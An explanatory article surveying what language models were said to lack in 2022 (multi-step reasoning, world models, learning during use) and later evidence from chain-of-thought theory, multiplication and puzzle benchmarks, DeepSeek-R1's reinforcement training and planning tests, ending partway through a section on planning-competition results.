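# Reasoning, world models and in-context learning in language models: what was missing in 2022 and what has changed since

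## What language models were said to lack in 2022 and 2023

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. By 2022 these models could write fluent prose, translate between languages and answer factual questions, but researchers disagreed sharply about what else they could do. Critics mainly argued that the models could not reason through many steps, had no internal model of the world, and could not learn while in use. Other researchers expected larger models and better prompts to close these gaps. Whether later models have closed them depends on exactly what the critics claimed, and some of those claims make sense only to someone who knows how a language model produces text.

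### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2024), a survey of more than 250 studies, gives the example "This is preposterous!", which a model might split into six tokens: this, is, prepo, ster, ous and the exclamation mark. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, usually between 10 and 100 in the models of 2022 and 2023. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention mixes in information from the other tokens, so the numbers for "bank" differ between a text about rivers and one about loans. The model then uses the last layer's output to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

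One run through the stack is a forward pass, and it yields one token. The software around the network picks the most probable token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of single predictions:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A model's weights are the numbers that determine what each layer computes. Chang and Bergen give a range of 100 million to 500 billion weights per model. During training, the network predicts the next token at every point in a huge body of text, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts each weight slightly to make the correct token more probable. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. Someone who types a question into a chatbot changes only the context, which is the text the network takes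 as input when it produces the next token. The context consists of the prompt, the earlier turns of the conversation and the model's own output so far.

A language model often performs a task better when its prompt includes a few solved examples, even though its weights haven't changed. Researchers call this in-context learning. The prompt can also include intermediate steps. *Augmented Language Models* (Mialon, Dessì and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a typical prompt of this type. In the solved example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the solution states that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The prompt then gives a new problem, in which a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. A model that follows the pattern writes that 3 apples are left, adds 6, and only then answers 9. These written steps are called a chain of thought. Developers later used reinforcement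 learning, a form of training that rewards successful outputs, to produce reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before every answer.

Writing things down before answering helps a language model because it allows more sequential computation. A network with L layers that must answer in the next token can do only L layers of sequential work, however hard the question. If it first writes k tokens, each one goes back into the context, and the available sequential work rises to as much as (k + 1) · L layers.

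### The charge about reasoning

In June 2022, Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues at Arizona State University argued in *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan* that the usual tests of reasoning in language models were too shallow to support the claims people drew from them. A word problem about popcorn sales takes a few steps of arithmetic, while planning requires the solver to keep track of how each action changes what is possible next. The group gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, the rules of a small world of coloured blocks, one solved example and a new arrangement to reach. It produced a valid plan in 3 cases out of 500.

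This did not surprise Valmeekam and colleagues. They argued that a language model supplies the most likely continuation of a prompt, which is not guaranteed to be a valid plan. They expressly declined to claim that no language model could ever reason about actions and their effects, although readers could take the argument, and especially the paper's title, as proof that language models cannot plan. They also admitted that their evidence that people find the tasks easy was anecdotal.

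### The charge about world models

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, based the second charge on how infants learn. In colloquium slides, LeCun (2022) pointed out that babies learn how the world works largely by watching it, with very little interaction at first, and he described common sense as a collection of models of the world. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds that a person or machine can use these models to judge what is likely, plausible or impossible.

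LeCun turned the idea into a design in a position paper of June 2022. The abstract, which Benzon reprints in *Yann LeCun, A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes agents with a "configurable predictive world model". A set of reading notes, *[LeCun] A path towards autonomous machine intelligence* (2022), lists the three problems behind the design: how machines can learn to represent the world, predict it and act in it mostly by observation; how they can reason and plan in ways that gradient-based learning can accommodate; and how they can represent plans at several levels of detail and over several time scales. The abstract does not mention language models, but it criticizes them by implication, because the design includes a component they lack, one built to predict the next state of the world. LeCun was blunter in a May 2025 interview, quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*,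 in which he ruled out reaching human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models).

*From language models to world models*, from the French data protection authority CNIL, describes a standing dispute over whether "world model" means understanding the world or predicting its future. A workable definition that includes something of both is an internal representation of the state of some domain, and of how that state changes, which the system uses to predict or act. The domain need not be the physical world and can be, for example, a chessboard. Training might produce the representation without anyone building it in by hand. Researchers look for it with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a given property from the network's internal activations.

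Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), a group of linguists and neuroscientists, made a related criticism based on the study of the brain. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* distinguishes two abilities that fluent speech makes easy to confuse. Formal competence is command of the language itself, including its vocabulary and grammar, such as which verb form goes with which subject. Functional competence is the use of language to do things in the world. It draws on reasoning, knowledge of the world, a sense of what other people intend, and the ability to keep track of who and what is where as a story unfolds (situation modelling). In people, the two abilities can be separated. Some patients with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and reason about cause and effect.

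By this measure GPT-3 was good at language and poor at thought. Mahowald and colleagues cite a test with invented creatures. A model told that a wug is a robin correctly rates it likely that a wug can fly. When it is also told that a dax is a penguin, it misjudges whether a dax can fly, because the information about the robin interferes. Models also wrote sentences such as "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown", which are grammatical but don't describe a consistent situation. In January 2023 Mahowald and colleagues judged functional competence to be still in its infancy. In a later version of the paper, they gave a milder assessment, calling it uneven and often dependent on specialised further training.

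### The charge about learning during use

Gadi Singer of Intel Labs listed continual learning among four properties that AI lacked, along with a world model, an understanding of other minds and the use of up-to-date context. *Beyond Input-Output Reasoning* (Singer, 2022) describes the standard practice as training a model once on a large batch of data and perhaps tuning it afterwards for a task. A model trained this way cannot make lasting updates from what it encounters after deployment. People learn all the time, which Singer says keeps their models of the world and of each other current.

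In-context learning answers Singer's complaint at best partly, because a model can adapt to examples in its prompt, but the adaptation disappears with the prompt. The complaint was about improvement from experience after deployment, whether that improvement is stored in the context, in notes or in changed weights. Mialon and colleagues, including LeCun, also listed continual learning for large models as an open research question. They partly blamed the models' size and need for data, which made the models impractical to maintain.

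### The case for scale and better prompts

Those who disagreed also had evidence. Mialon and colleagues report work by Wei and others in 2022 in which language models could do certain tasks from a few examples only above a certain size. Chain-of-thought prompting seemed to follow the same pattern and generally needed models with more than 100 billion weights. Kojima and others added "Let's think step by step" to a question, without giving any examples, and large models did markedly better on arithmetic problems. Earlier failures might therefore have been due to the prompts rather than a lack of ability.

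Optimists could also point out that more data and larger networks had already taught models grammar, though this was weak evidence that scale would supply the other abilities they lacked. Linguists had long argued that nobody could learn the hierarchical structure of sentences from the statistics of text alone, and Mahowald and colleagues, who were critics in other respects, agreed that language models had overturned this claim. But every sentence in a training text shows grammar, whereas much common knowledge hardly appears there, since people seldom bother to write that wheels are round. Chang and Bergen found that models with hundreds of billions of weights still made commonsense errors and stated falsehoods, so scale had improved the models' text much more evenly than their thinking.

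### Three readings of a failure

Much of the argument over what language models lacked mixed three claims of different strength. The weakest was only that certain models got certain problems wrong. A stronger claim was that text prediction is the wrong way to teach an ability, though the same network might learn it from other data or another objective. The strongest was that no training would help, because the network as built cannot carry out the computation.

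Mahowald and colleagues made claims of all three types. They reported failures, and they argued that next-word prediction on ordinary web text was insufficient for functional competence, because it makes a model sensitive to the phrasing of a prompt, because people write about the unusual and leave out the obvious, and because patterns in text generalize poorly to unfamiliar cases. They also wrote that language models were "by design" incapable of tracking information over long contexts, citing input windows of 512 to 2,048 tokens. But they denied that systems built on language models must have hard limits. Singer's charge is harder to classify, because developers choose to stop gradient descent at release and the network itself doesn't prevent them from continuing it.

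Results on GSM8K, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, show why the difference matters. Mialon and colleagues collected the scores below, which give the percentage of problems solved. The first two models are from OpenAI. PaLM, which has 540 billion weights, is from Google.

| Model | Direct answer | Written steps | Written steps and calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 15.6 | 46.9 | 46.9 |
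| code-davinci-002 | 19.7 | 63.1 | 65.4 |
| PaLM 540B | 17.0 | 54.0 | 58.0 |

A critic who tested PaLM only on direct answers might have concluded that it could not do school arithmetic, because it missed five problems in six. With written steps, the same model solved more than half, which refutes the test reading for the problems it now got right. The result also weakens the training reading. The weights were identical in both conditions, so training had already supplied whatever the model needed for the extra 37 points, beyond the worked examples in the prompt. The result does not affect the architecture reading, which concerns what the network can compute in a single forward pass, because the written steps gave it many passes.

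Mahowald and colleagues limited their claims to "pure" language models, trained only to predict text. They did not count ChatGPT as one, because OpenAI had also trained it on human feedback. If a model with such extra training passes a test that GPT-3 failed, the result refutes the claim that language models fail it. It does not refute Mahowald and colleagues, and may even support them, since they had said that text prediction alone would not be enough. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) leaves both deeper readings open. It suggests that if formal and functional competence turn out not to be separate inside the networks, better functional competence may require new training procedures or new architectures.

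Claims about the limits of an architecture can also turn out to be wrong. Describing the 2,048-token window as a limit "by design" was too strong, because it was a property of particular models. Chang and Bergen describe ways of encoding word order that let a network handle longer texts than it saw in training.

LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, grants that AI writes code, passes the bar exam and wins the International Mathematical Olympiad, but asks why it still lacks common sense. His position is legitimate because he names achievements that would count against it, such as an AI learning to drive in 20 hours of practice.

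### Three questions about a later success

The first step in tracing a failure from 2022 to the present is to check whether models now pass the original test. The check must use the same problems and the same scoring, and success on a similar, easier test is not enough. Once the best models all score close to the maximum, the test is saturated and no longer distinguishes between them.

Another question is whether models still succeed when a test is changed or made harder. Mahowald and colleagues warn that models can memorise test materials from their training data (contamination), and that a model may rely on superficial overlaps between words and drop to chance when these are removed. One remedy is obfuscation, which replaces the meaningful names in a problem with arbitrary ones but keeps its logic the same. Another is to add constraints. In a study by Collins, Wong and others, which Mahowald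 and colleagues describe, people and GPT-3 were asked how they would get a sofa onto the roof of a house, and human judges rated the answers out of 7. On this question, GPT-3 scored 3.6 and people 4.8. When the question ruled out options such as a pulley, a ladder or a crane, GPT-3 proposed cutting the bottom off the sofa and breaking the windows. Its score fell to 2.7 while people scored 5.0, which widened the gap from 1.2 points to 2.3.

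A model's result also depends on the help it had, which may be a chain of thought, a tool such as a calculator, or a harness, the software that supplies prompts, tools, memory and context management during a test. Researchers did not agree on which kinds of help to count. Mahowald and colleagues excluded models with a "mental scratchpad" of intermediate computations from their study because they considered the contents non-linguistic. Mialon and colleagues focused entirely on such aids, and conceded that nobody fully understood whether a model that writes out steps is really reasoning or merely producing a longer context that makes the right answer more likely. A success with aids is still real, but it should be credited to the model and its aids together. PaLM scored 54 per cent with its own written steps, and adding a calculator raised the score by 4 points.

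## Long calculations and puzzles

Multiplying two long numbers only requires doing many small steps correctly and in the right order, so it is a convenient test of whether language models can reason through many steps. A tester can lengthen the problem one digit at a time, and the right answer is never in dispute. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) ran the best-known version of this test, along with a logic puzzle about houses and their owners and a problem in which the solver picks numbers from a list to get the highest sum without picking two that are next to each other. Accuracy fell in much the same way on all three tasks as the problems grew.

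### Multiplication digit by digit

Dziri and colleagues treat each problem as a graph of small operations. To compute 7 × 49, the solver multiplies 7 by 9 to get 63, writes down 3 and carries 6, then multiplies 7 by 4 and adds the carry to get 34, which gives 343. Each result is a point in the graph, and lines connect it to the results it depends on. The longest path from the input digits to the answer shows how many steps must be done in sequence. Longer numbers make the graph deeper and wider. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes 9 one-digit products and multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16, and the solver must then add up the partial results.

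Between January and May 2023, researchers gave several models 500 test problems per task. On three-digit by three-digit multiplication, ChatGPT got 55 per cent right and GPT-4 59 per cent. *Faith and fate* (Dziri, 2023), a summary for the Allen Institute for AI, adds that GPT-4 fell to 4 per cent on four-digit numbers. When the prompt included examples with every step written out, GPT-4's score on three-digit numbers rose to 92 per cent, but accuracy on the hardest problems stayed near zero.

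To test whether the models had been trained on too little multiplication, the group trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication questions with their answers, up to four digits by two. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had been trained on but failed on larger ones. Training on questions with the working written out gave the same result. The group continued one run for 420,000 training steps, at a cost of $50,000, to see whether the model would suddenly learn the general method long after its scores had levelled off, but it didn't.

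Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models match fragments of calculations they have already seen and do not learn the procedure. Their main evidence is that a test problem's partial calculations appeared much more often in the training data when the model got the problem right. They also found that a model can get the first and last digits of a product right without doing the full calculation, because the last digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers and the first digit depends mostly on their first digits. In four-digit by two-digit problems, a size the model had not trained on, 82.3 per cent of the correct final answers came with at least one mistake in the written steps.

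That last figure is hard to explain if the model follows its own working. The count of fragments is weaker evidence because it is a correlation, and a pupil who has learned long multiplication also does best on the combinations he has practised most. The group also found that propagation errors, which are steps computed correctly from a wrong earlier result, usually outnumbered new mistakes. They took this as a sign that the models could do single steps but could not put them together. But a single slip early in a calculation produces many propagation errors later, even if the solver's method is faultless.

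Newer models can handle longer calculations, but they still have a limit. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that frontier models stay above 50 per cent accuracy on multiplication up to eight digits, while smaller models collapse at four. Every model tested fails at fifteen digits, where a multiplication needs 225 one-digit products. The source of the difficulty has not changed much. *Close enough?* (2026) tests a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, and finds that its accuracy generally falls as more columns involve a carry, which makes one column depend on another.

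### Why written steps help

Researchers work out exactly how much a single forward pass can compute by comparing the network with a circuit of simple logic gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain in which each gate needs the previous gate's result.

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove a limit on transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. If a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision answers directly, it can solve only problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth does not grow with the length of the input. If it first writes T intermediate tokens, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve. Roughly, each token can record the output of one gate, which the next forward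 pass uses to compute the output of another.

The number of written steps matters as well. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that written steps add little if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the number grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can imitate a machine that reads symbols one by one and updates its state after each, as in following a ball under shuffled cups. Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on problems like this, including long sequences of shuffles and repeated squaring. The networks needed only a few layers when they wrote out steps, but otherwise needed a great many or failed altogether. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) treats it as established that transformers with a chain of thought are strictly more powerful than those without.

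These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but they don't guarantee that training will find them or explain why GPT-4 failed at four digits. Dziri and colleagues point out that all three of their tasks belong to a class of problems that transformers can in principle express.

A much smaller model shows what the shortage of depth may look like. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a network with 6 layers and about 10.6 million weights that learned to multiply by splitting the numbers. It rewrites 983 × 43 as (900 + 80 + 3) × (40 + 3) and gets the one-digit products and the zeros right, but it fails when the format then requires it to add as many as nine numbers in one step. It solved 0.0 per cent of multi-digit problems, although it could add two numbers almost perfectly. The study's explanation is that six layers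 cannot add nine numbers at once, but this is an inference from the model's written output. An obvious remedy would be to write a running total after each addition. A chain of thought helps only if each written step is small enough for one pass, so a model has to learn what to write down.

### Training on answers that a program can check

At first, models learned to write out their steps from human examples, either in the prompt or in extra training. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a way to do without most of these examples. The Chinese company DeepSeek started with an ordinary language model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and trained it by reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers.

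1. The model writes 16 solutions to the same question, each up to 32,768 tokens long (65,536 later in training). They differ because the software draws the tokens at random.
2. A program checks the final answers. For mathematics it compares them with the known result, and for programming it runs the code on test cases. As Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* explains, a correct solution earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. A separate reward covers the format.
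3. The program compares each solution's reward with the average for its group. Solution i with reward rᵢ gets the score Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.
4. Gradient descent changes the weights so that the tokens of solutions with positive scores become more probable and those of solutions with negative scores become less so. Limits on the size of each change stop the model from drifting too far at once.

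If 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct solution scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one solution is correct, it scores about +3.87, so a rare success has a stronger effect on training. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies this as a critical weakness of the method and notes that one variant, DAPO, discards such questions. The model must therefore solve a problem at least occasionally before this training can make it reliable.

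DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions in each. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and reached 86.7 per cent when testers took the most common answer from many attempts. R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese, so DeepSeek also trained the released version, R1, on examples of readable reasoning. R1 scored 79.8 per cent, according to Nature Asia.

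The reward depended only on the final answer and the format, not on how the model reasoned. Yet the model's solutions grew longer during training, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. At one stage it began to use the word "wait" much more often. In one example it stops partway through its algebra and goes back to the original equation. Reinforcement learning may have amplified a habit already present in the base model's training text, since people sometimes write down their second thoughts.

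DeepSeek changed the training but not the type of network, so the result is mainly evidence against critics who thought a network that produces one token at a time could never solve such problems.

### Do errors compound?

LeCun had an argument of exactly that kind, and it ought to hit reasoning models hardest, since they write the most. In seminar slides that PPC Land quotes, he assumes that each token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If the errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

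P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) calculates that, at an error rate of 1 per cent per token, a chain of 100 tokens is right only about 37 per cent of the time. At the same error rate per step, a model would complete a 1,000-step proof correctly about once in 23,000 attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004).

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, observes that the algebra is correct. But the assumptions that errors are independent and that a model cannot recover from them are doubtful. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. The assumption about recovery affects the result more, however. Suppose a model catches and repairs nine errors in ten before continuing. The effective error rate falls from 1 per cent to 0.1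 per cent, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. That is roughly 8,500 times the chance without repair. Repair only delays the decay, though, and at 10,000 steps the probability is back to about 0.00005.

If the model can also return to an old mistake, the decay can stop altogether. Dziri and colleagues proved a result that shows this, though they used it to argue the opposite. Let ε be the probability that a correct calculation goes wrong at the next step, and c the probability that a wrong one comes right again. The probability sₙ of being right after n steps is then

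sₙ = (1 − ε − c) · sₙ₋₁ + c

and over a long chain it settles at c / (c + ε). (Dziri and colleagues treat c as an upper limit, so in their version this value is a ceiling.) They assumed that c is much smaller than ε, because a solver working from a wrong number hits the right one only by luck. In that case the long-run accuracy is close to zero. For a model that rereads its work, luck is no longer the only way back. With ε at 1 per cent and c at 9 per cent, the same formula gives 90 per cent, however long the chain.

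The size of c depends on the model and the task, and there are reasons not to assume it is large. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separates noticing an error, finding it and fixing it, and cites growing evidence that models do all three poorly without an outside check. Recovery is therefore much more likely in a calculation that a program can test than in an essay. The paper also proposes that stronger models make deeper errors, which are harder to correct.

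Errors are also not independent, which can make success either more or less likely than independence would imply. *Beyond Exponential Decay* argues that only some tokens are decisive. If only 100 tokens out of 1,000 carry a risk of error, the probability of success at a 1 per cent error rate is about 0.37, even without any repairs. But mistakes may also make later mistakes more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which every error left in the context raises the later error rate, though nobody has fitted it to data. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) found that models predict the last digit of a product better when the earlier digits are correct. The paper suggests that a model that has written something wrong may continue as if its task were to produce wrong answers.

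The numbers from *Faith and Fate* don't fit a constant error rate either. If GPT-4's 59 per cent on three-digit multiplication came from independent errors in 9 one-digit products, each product would be right about 94 per cent of the time. Four-digit multiplication needs 16 products, so GPT-4 would have scored 39 per cent, but it scored 4 per cent. It was answering without writing out the steps, so too little computation before the answer seems a better explanation than an accumulation of independent errors.

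### Word problems with changed numbers and useless facts

Long multiplication tests whether a model can carry out a procedure. Word problems also test whether it can pick the right one, but the worry was that models had memorised the usual questions. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple took 100 questions from GSM8K, the school arithmetic set on which PaLM scored 54 per cent with written steps, and turned each into a template with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in every template 50 times to make 50 versions of the same test. A model that understood the questions should score about the same on all of them.

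Many models' scores varied from version to version and were often lower than on the original questions, especially when the numbers changed. The effect was tiny for the best models of the time. GPT-4o scored 95 per cent on the original hundred questions and averaged almost the same on the new versions. Adding two further clauses to each problem lowered GPT-4o's score to 88 per cent, while OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, stayed at 94.

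Every model also did worse when the researchers added a sentence that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is still 190, but several models subtracted the five. With such sentences added, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 63 per cent and o1-preview's to 77 per cent, and the worst-affected model lost about 65 per cent of its accuracy.

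The Apple group took these results as evidence that the models copy reasoning steps from their training data. That is plausible for the models that did worse when the numbers were changed, but it doesn't fit GPT-4o's results on that test. The tests that added irrelevant sentences show only that models treat every number in a school problem as relevant. Schoolchildren often do this too, and the study did not test any people. Reasoning training had reduced the problem by late 2024 but had not solved it.

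*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) gives models multiplication problems as typed text, images and audio. In all three formats, a simple measure of the work involved, the total number of digits times the number of non-zero digits, strongly predicts accuracy. So the difficulty comes at least partly from the amount of calculation, not just from how the problem is presented.

### The Tower of Hanoi and its replies

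In June 2025 another Apple team, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size the researchers could increase. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The second puzzle was a river crossing with a small boat and rules about who may be left with whom. The other two involved jumping checkers and stacking blocks. The team compared how Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models performed with and without long reasoning, using simulators to check every move.

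The results fell into three ranges of difficulty. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both types fell to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write shorter chains of thought, even though they had tokens left. Giving the models the complete method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt did not help much.

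The Tower of Hanoi is an awkward test because the shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, as the table shows. The probabilities assume a fixed error rate per move and no corrections, and the last column assumes ten tokens per move.

| Disks | Moves | Success at 1% error | Success at 0.1% error | Tokens for the moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
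| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0 | 2% | 40,950 |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 0 | about 0 | 327,670 |

A model with the right method and a steady 1 per cent error rate would therefore usually solve small puzzles but almost always fail at ten disks. On a chart, its accuracy would seem to collapse suddenly, even though the way it reasons had not changed.

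Lawsen (2025) made a different objection in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short reply written with help from Claude. The models could write at most about 64,000 tokens, far too few to list the 32,767 moves needed for 15 disks, and some wrote that they were cutting the list short. When asked instead for a program that prints the 15-disk solution, the models Lawsen tried could write one. The Apple team had also counted some impossible river crossings as failures by the models. Under the puzzle's rules, six or more pairs of travellers cannot all get across in a boat for three.

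The objection about impossible puzzles is correct. The one about output limits explains only some of the results, because the models already failed at ten disks, where the moves fit easily into 64,000 tokens. Writing a program shows that a model knows the method, but it is a different task from carrying out the moves. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests on both puzzles. Models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they were asked for the solution in smaller portions. On river crossings that could be solved, the models succeeded with more than 100 pairs.

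With enough checking, however, a model can complete a very long puzzle. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) used a model to complete the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their software gave the model the strategy and the current position, asked for one move at a time, and sampled answers until one move led the others by a set number of votes. Voting makes mistakes much rarer. If each vote is independently right 99 per cent of the time and a move needs a lead of three, the chance of accepting a wrong move is about one in a million, which gives a 34 per cent chance of finishing without a mistake. A lead of four raises this to 99 per cent. The result depended heavily on the software, but it shows that a small error rate per step does not rule out long chains of steps.

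Without such a harness, reasoning models can still fail at very simple puzzles. In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek R1, GPT-5 and OpenAI's open model GPT-oss 120B on a simplified version of Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto targets. The player, box and target all lie in one straight corridor, so the correct answer is the same move repeated the right number of times. Accuracy dropped steadily once the solution needed more than 25 moves, and it passed through the same three ranges that Shojaee and colleagues had described. Monti and colleagues suspect a basic limit on planning ahead, but their own analysis points more to counting errors. They suggest that a small chance of miscounting the squares compounds with the length of the corridor. Output limits probably don't explain the failures, since the models had 32,768 tokens for an answer of at most about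 100 letters. However, the test used medium reasoning effort, and newer models have since replaced all three.

### Research mathematics in 2026

Despite these failures at counting and copying, language models can now solve some research-level mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of original problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its top level, Tier 4, contains research-level problems that can take specialists weeks, each with a definite answer that a program can check. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent. It then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

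The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected set, described in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. The new Tier 4 has 43 problems. Some of the early failures may have been correct answers marked wrong under the old answer key, but corrections on this scale cannot explain a rise from 5 to almost 98 per cent.

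A high score on Tier 4 shows that a model can find the answer to a very hard problem. It is weaker evidence that every step of the reasoning is sound, because the program checks only the final answer. Tier 4 questions are also the type that reasoning models train on, with one definite answer that can be checked quickly. In Epoch's 2025 tests, the models could run Python code while they worked, so they did not have to do long multiplications themselves.

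## Planning, from Blocksworld to competition problems

Planning is a stricter test of long reasoning than FrontierMath, where a program checks only the final answer. In planning, the answer is the whole list of steps, and one impossible step makes the plan invalid. Planning was also the subject of one of the bluntest claims made in 2022 about what language models could not do.

A planning problem consists of an initial state, a set of actions and a goal. Researchers usually write all three in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation. A domain file describes the kinds of object and the actions, and a task file lists the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Each action a has preconditions, pre(a), which must be true before anyone can perform it. Its effects are the facts it makes true, add(a),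 and the facts it makes false, del(a). An action is possible in state s only if s contains everything in pre(a), and it leads to the state

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

which is the old set of facts without the deleted ones and with the new ones. A plan is a list of actions in which each is possible when its turn comes and after which every fact in the goal is true. A program that searches for such lists is a planner.

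### A three-block problem

In Blocksworld, a hand moves blocks one at a time. It can pick a block up from the table, put it down on the table, unstack it from another block or stack it on another block. To take a block, the hand must be empty and the block must be clear, with nothing on top of it. Suppose C is on A, A and B are on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C.

| Step | Action | Why it is possible | Result |
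|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C is clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds C, A is clear |
| 2 | Put C down | The hand holds C | C is on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | B is clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | C is clear | B is on C |
| 5 | Pick up A | A is clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds A |
| 6 | Stack A on B | B is clear | A is on B, B is on C |

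After step 2, the solver can easily make the mistake of putting A on B straight away. This achieves half the goal, but A then has to come off again before B can move, so the plan takes ten actions instead of six. The longer plan is still acceptable in satisficing planning, where any valid plan counts, but not in optimal planning, which accepts only the shortest plan.

A plan validator such as VAL, the standard tool, goes through a plan much as the table does, checking each action's preconditions, updating the state, and comparing the final state with the goal. It needs no reference plan, so it accepts any plan that works. Checking a plan takes a single pass, but finding one may require searching through an enormous number of arrangements.

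### The failures of 2022 and 2023

GPT-3 failed 497 of the 500 problems in the first test by Valmeekam and colleagues, who then turned the test into a public benchmark called PlanBench. Its Blocksworld problems are small: they have at most five blocks and can be solved in 16 steps or fewer, according to *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025).

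PlanBench also has an obfuscated version, Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces words such as "unstack" with uninformative names. A planner solves both versions equally well because it treats names as labels, but a system that knows about blocks only from text loses every hint the words supplied. In early tests, obfuscation made language models fail almost completely, according to Corrêa and colleagues.

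According to *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026), the Arizona group concluded that the models were recalling plans that looked roughly right and were not working out how each action changes the state. In 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati, a member of the group, went further with several colleagues. They argued that language models cannot produce correct plans on their own because they have no internal world model, but are useful for proposing candidate plans to an outside checker, a combination they called LLM-Modulo. Some evidence supports this approach. According to Monti and colleagues, OpenAI's o1-preview solved about 10 to 12 per cent of a set of Sokoban puzzles alone and about 43 per cent in an LLM-Modulo system.

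Kambhampati makes a claim about language models' ability and also gives engineering advice, which could be sound even if the claim is false.

### Problems from a planning competition

Corrêa and colleagues tested the claim about ability using much harder problems. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new problems in each, 360 in all, so that no model could have seen the exact problems in training. The Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, and some need plans of more than 1,000 steps.

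Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per problem and no tools, and VAL checked the result. Three classical planners served as baselines, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. The strongest baseline, Scorpion Maidu, the winner of the competition's satisficing track, solved 234 problems.

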